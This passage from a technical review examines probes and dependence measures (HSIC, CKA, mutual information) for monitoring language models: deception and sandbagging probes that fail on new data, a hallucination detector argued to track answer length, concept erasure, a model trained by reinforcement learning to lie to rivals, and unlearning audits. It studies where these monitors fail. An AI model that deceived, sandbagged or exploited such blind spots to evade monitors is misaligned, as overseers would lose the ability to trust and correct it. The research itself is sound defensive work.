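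So matching a probe to a particular threat seems to help, but these probes are still far from usable as alarms. If the scores for dangerous and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal spread, a probe with an AUC of 0.797 catches about one dangerous case in eight at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

The network did contain the information. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on each test set, and these had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports the same gap in a Llama model. A probe trained on role-play scenarios had an AUC of 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A probe trained on sandbagging itself, using only 100 directions taken from the role-play data, had an AUC of 0.869.

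They then looked for a subset of those directions on which a probe trained only on role-play would also detect sandbagging. About 14 directions were enough for an AUC of 0.832, but finding them required labeled examples of sandbagging. When a language model instead chose directions by how general their meaning seemed, the AUC was 0.662. A high dependence score, including high mutual information, shows that some readout works on the data at hand. The main limit of any such score for a designer is that the behavior the monitor will encounter may require a different readout.

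### HSIC as a hallucination signal

The studies above use probes, but *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) builds a detector directly on a dependence measure. (This is not the Chatterjee who proposed ξ.) The detector, HIDE, looks for hallucinations, which are answers that are false or unsupported by the source text. The idea is that a model's activity while generating a sound answer should depend on its activity while processing the question, and that this dependence should weaken when the model hallucinates.

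HIDE selects up to 20 keyword tokens from the question and the same number from the answer, then computes a version of HSIC on their activations in a middle layer. It treats a low score as a sign of hallucination. The method needs no training and only one answer per question. Its AUC, averaged over four question sets, was between 0.69 and 0.74 for each of six models. It usually beat other methods that need only one answer, and was about as good as methods that compare five answers.

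The score may not measure dependence. HSIC needs pairs of observations that belong together, but HIDE pairs tokens by their keyword rank, so the two tokens in a pair have no natural connection. HIDE also changes the denominators in the unbiased formula so that it works with fewer than four tokens. If the kernel rates all tokens as almost equally similar, the unbiased formula gives zero, but HIDE's formula gives (n − 1)/n² regardless of what the tokens are, where n is the number of tokens compared.

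All six worked examples that Chatterjee and colleagues give match this expression:

| Tokens compared | HIDE score | (n − 1)/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 14 (two examples) | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 19 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

In these examples, the score therefore measures answer length. The recommended threshold of 0.12 flags every answer with eight or more selected tokens, plus those with only one. The six examples come from a single model, but other results fit the same explanation. The AUC hardly changed across layers and most kernels, or when the team varied the kernel's width parameter a million-fold. With the ordinary biased HSIC formula, no score exceeded 0.00000000003.

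Answer length can be a good predictor in such tests. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it closely resembled a reference answer, and the references were often only a few words long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that scoring answers by word overlap makes hallucination detectors look better than they are, and that answer length alone can perform as well as complex detectors.

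A simple check is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a different detector, dividing the answers into four equal groups by length. The AUC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length can't explain that detector's success. The AUC was lower, at 0.865, among the longest tenth of answers, but that subset had only 31 answers.

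## Showing that a concept or capability is absent

A developer may cite a low dependence score as evidence that a model encodes no knowledge of how to make nerve agents, or that further training has removed this knowledge. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a dependence may exist that the measure cannot detect or that the sample is too small to reveal. The table lists what we could conclude from each score if we knew the true distribution.

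| Score | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of 0 | The unit is never active on the concept | The concept may suppress the unit |
| Pearson's r of 0 for one unit | The average activation is the same with and without the concept | Differences in spread or shape |
| AUC of 0.5 | The unit ranks inputs with the concept above the others half the time | Responses in the middle of the range |
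| Pearson's r of 0 for every neuron in a layer, or linear CKA of 0 | Linear predictors are no better than a constant, under convex losses | Nonlinear predictors, and some thresholds |
| Usable information of 0 | No predictor in the chosen family beats a constant | All other predictors |
| Mutual information, distance correlation or Gaussian-kernel HSIC of 0 | Component and label are independent | Other components, labels and inputs |

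Even the last row's conclusion about single units doesn't extend to a whole layer, because two units can each be independent of a concept that they completely determine together.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model's activations determine the text it has processed, so the true mutual information between a whole layer and a concept is almost never zero. A claim that a concept is absent therefore only makes sense if it means that a stated family of probes cannot extract the concept, or if the concept concerns facts that are not in the prompt.

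### Equal averages and the LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved what zero covariance rules out. For a layer's activity X and a concept label C, these statements are equivalent:

- Every neuron in the layer has zero covariance with C.
- The average activity is the same with and without the concept.
- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

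A layer that satisfies them *linearly guards* the concept. Convex losses include cross-entropy and squared error, which researchers normally use to train probes.

The proof that equal averages defeat linear predictors uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, the average loss of a linear predictor b + w·X is therefore at least its loss at the class's average activity. If both classes have the same average μ, then

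E[loss(b + w·X, C)] ≥ E[loss(b + w·μ, C)].

The number b + w·μ is the same for every input, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight vector in the direction of their difference lowers the cross-entropy.

The LEACE method edits activations so that every class has the same average. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in all directions, removes the direction along which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalize the class averages, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

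The theorem doesn't cover accuracy at a threshold, because that is not a convex loss. Suppose a unit's activity is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the activity is 1 in 90 percent of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so r is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 detects the concept in 90 percent of the cases where it is present, with no false positives.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on those data has, by construction, an AUC of exactly 0.5 on them. This AUC is not evidence about new inputs.

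Their main result is that hiding a concept across all patients can leave it detectable within subgroups. They studied chest X-rays, trying to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a tube. If the average activity depended on the diagnosis but not on the tube within each diagnosis, patients with and without tubes would still have different overall averages. Making those averages equal therefore means either losing the linear signal for the diagnosis or leaving a difference between patients with and without tubes who share a diagnosis. After LEACE, an attack that ignored the diagnosis did worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

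In practice, the largest gap in showing that a concept is absent is that nonlinear probes may still detect it. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased sycophancy, gender and safety labels from the middle layers of 13 language models, which gave 39 test cases. After erasure with LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the concept about 19 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common label. It performed at chance in only 5 of the 39 cases.

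### What 50 positive inputs can rule out

Distance correlation and HSIC don't have this blind spot in theory, but a sample only shows that a test with limited power found nothing. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 labeled inputs, 50 of them with the concept, and tests one unit whose activations follow equally wide bell curves in the two classes. The gap between the class averages has a standard error of

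√(1/50 + 1/4,950) = 0.142 standard deviations.

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test has 80 percent power if the true gap is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.40 standard deviations. The same calculation for larger searches gives:

| What the researcher tests | Smallest gap with 80% power | AUC at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, difference in averages | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 units, with Bonferroni correction | 0.77 | 0.71 |
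| A whole layer, with distance correlation or linear CKA | 2.1 | 0.93 |

The last row assumes a layer with 4,000 directions that vary independently and a concept that shifts one of them. The test would have a one-in-five chance of missing a concept that a probe on the right direction could detect with an AUC of 0.93. With 100 equally important directions instead of 4,000, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.9.

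Even with a million inputs that lack the concept, the standard error for one unit would be 0.141. Halving the smallest detectable gap takes 200 inputs that contain the concept.

These figures are for a shift in the average, which is the easiest kind of dependence to find. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, showed that the power of kernel and distance-based tests falls polynomially as dimensions are added, if the strength of the dependence is kept comparable. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that when two high-dimensional variables are dependent but none of their components are correlated, a standard test based on distance correlation detects the dependence no more often than it raises false alarms.

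An upper limit is more informative than "not significant". Even if the observed gap for the single unit is exactly zero, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 0.28 standard deviations in each direction, so the unit's AUC could be as high as 0.58.

### Removing nonlinear dependence

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove a concept completely by minimizing HSIC. Earlier kernel methods mapped the activations into the kernel's feature space and erased the concept linearly there, which left nonlinear patterns in that space for other probes to use. Obliviator instead repeats two steps:

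1. Train a small network to rewrite the activations so that their HSIC with the unwanted concept falls, while their HSIC with the original activations stays high. If labels for a useful task are available, keep the HSIC with those high too.
2. Find functions of the new activations that best track the useful information and have zero covariance with the unwanted concept. Use their values as input to the next round.

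Akbari and colleagues could only minimize an estimate of HSIC based on an approximate kernel, so they also checked the result with probes. They trained ten probes of two types and reported the highest accuracy among them.

One of their side experiments shows why a single probe is not enough to establish that a concept is absent. After a simpler version of the erasure, neural-network probes were at chance, but a support vector machine, a different type of classifier, was still about 80 percent accurate. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The concept was still present after the erasure, but in a form that made the neural networks hard to train.

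The full method brought the probes close to chance, but how much it reduced accuracy on another task depended on the data. In one test, the researchers removed race, labeled by dialect, from representations of tweets and measured how well a classifier could still predict sentiment. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, lowering the accuracy for race to 55 percent reduced the accuracy for sentiment only from 75.4 to 74.5 percent. In a skewed sample, where 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 percent. Some loss is unavoidable in such a sample, because knowing the sentiment is enough to guess the dialect correctly 80 percent of the time.

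Obliviator was less successful in a later comparison by Avitan and colleagues. It reduced a nonlinear probe to chance in 13 of 39 cases when they allowed at most a one-point loss in accuracy on a related concept, and in 17 when they allowed up to ten points. Their own method did so in 35 cases with the ten-point limit. The comparison probably favors their method, because they used small neural networks both to guide its erasure and to test the result. Obliviator's side experiment showed that such a network can be at chance while another classifier still predicts the concept.

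### A truth probe with an AUC near zero

An AUC of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair of inputs the wrong way round, so it is not a sign that the concept is absent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen to a probe that seems to work perfectly.

In the experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model must tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and the assignment changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the output letter.

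Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely, then trained linear probes to predict the true bit from the final layer. Probes trained only on ally prompts averaged an AUC of 0.006 on rival prompts across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival prompts.

The cause is *aliasing*: two different labels are identical on all the training data. With allies, the true bit is also the answer the model should give. A "truth" probe trained on ally prompts is therefore the same probe as an "assigned answer" probe, and the training data can't show which of the two it tracks. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two labels must add up to 1. A probe with an AUC of 0.006 for the truth has an AUC of 0.994 for the assigned answer. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude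 that the model had stopped representing the truth.

Good results on held-out data of the same kind don't rule this out. In a version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, one probe trained on a particular system prompt and another carried over from a reference prompt were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally prompts. On the same rival prompts, the first probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the second had an AUC of 0.986.

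The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples and needed labeled cases of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may not have. They may also have detected only a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. In a further test, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUC of 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but that model deceived rivals only part of the time.

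The decodable bit also had little effect on behavior in the original game. Pushing the trained Gemma model's activity along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

### Auditing what a model has unlearned

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. To show that it worked, an auditor has to distinguish information in the activations from the ability to produce an answer. A model's activations can encode that a question is about nerve agents even if the model can't answer it, and a model that refuses to answer may still be able to.

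In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether an input belonged to the data a model was supposed to forget. The probes still succeeded after all the major unlearning methods the researchers tried, even where tests of the model's output suggested that it had forgotten the data. The researchers then divided the information about membership into a part that only the original model had and a part that the original and unlearned models shared. They call the shared part *residual knowledge*.

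But a probe might separate the forgotten texts from the others even in a model that never trained on them, if the two sets differ in subject or style. The result shows that the unlearned model still distinguishes the two sets, but not that it can state the forgotten facts.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) avoids this problem by using facts that are not in the prompt. Kaleem invented 156 people, gave each a birth city from a list of 12, taught two small language models the cities of 108 of them, and then had the models forget 48. Each prompt contains only an invented name, so a probe tested on people it was not trained on can predict the city only if the model supplies the information.

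Kaleem compared the unlearned models with two kinds of reference model. The *never-taught* models were trained without the 48 facts. In the *suppressed* models, unlearning changed only the upper layers, so the lower layers still contained the facts. Both kinds rarely gave the right city, so their behavior couldn't distinguish them (AUC 0.51 to 0.58, including on reworded questions). Internal measures separated them much better, as the first column shows. The other columns cover two real unlearning methods, NPO, which penalizes the forgotten answers, and RMU, which pushes activations toward a random direction.

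| AUC against a never-taught model | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which answer that layer would produce. Both methods seem to have removed the facts, judging by the linear probe. But with 48 people in each group, and if we treat the two sets of scores as independent, a test has 80 percent power only when the true AUC is about 0.67 or more. The probe results therefore don't rule out some remaining information.

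The last row shows that the models are not equivalent to never-taught ones, since they all give the correct city a much lower probability than a model that never learned it. For NPO, part of this drop is general damage, because it also occurs for people no model was taught about, but the drop for the forgotten people was 8 to 32 nats larger. Kaleem argues that nothing would lead a model without the fact to rank the true city below the others. The drop would be strong evidence of remaining knowledge if it were limited to the true city, but training may have lowered the probability of every city for those people.

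Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested which audit measures best separate models trained on the data from models that were not. They trained 30 one-billion-parameter models of each kind and compared 20 measures. CKA between a model's layers and those of a model never trained on the data was the worst, with an AUC of 0.648. CKA reflects a layer's overall geometry, which training can change without removing a fact. The logit lens had an AUC of 0.927, and the best output-based measure had 0.947.

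Their own measure had the highest AUC, 0.971. It copies activity from the unlearned model into the original one, layer by layer, at the positions where the original would produce the forgotten answer. If the original model still gives the answer a high probability, the copied activity contained the information needed to produce it. The score compares the drop in probability with the drop caused by activity from a model that was never taught the answer. It runs from 0 (nothing erased) to 1 (erased to the level of the never-taught model).

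For one forgotten answer, "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and the copying method gave 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had distorted the activity so that the fixed output step could no longer decode it, while the original model's later layers still could. This shows that the information was still there, but not whether the unlearned model can use it, because the later layers that decoded it belonged to the original model.

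Behavioral tests are also limited by sample size. If a model fails all of 50 independent test questions, its true success rate on such questions could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Both audits concern memorized facts, mostly in models with about a billion parameters or fewer, although Lee and colleagues checked their measure on models with 3 and 8 billion. The audits don't show how well the same measures would detect a skill such as writing attack software, which has no single correct answer to look for.

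Both also need a comparison model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten, and Kaleem notes that retraining without that data is too expensive for large models. Lee and colleagues found that their measure ranks 150 unlearned models almost identically with or without this reference (a rank correlation of 0.994). Without it, however, the score has no fixed upper limit, so an auditor can tell which of two models has forgotten more but not whether either has forgotten everything.
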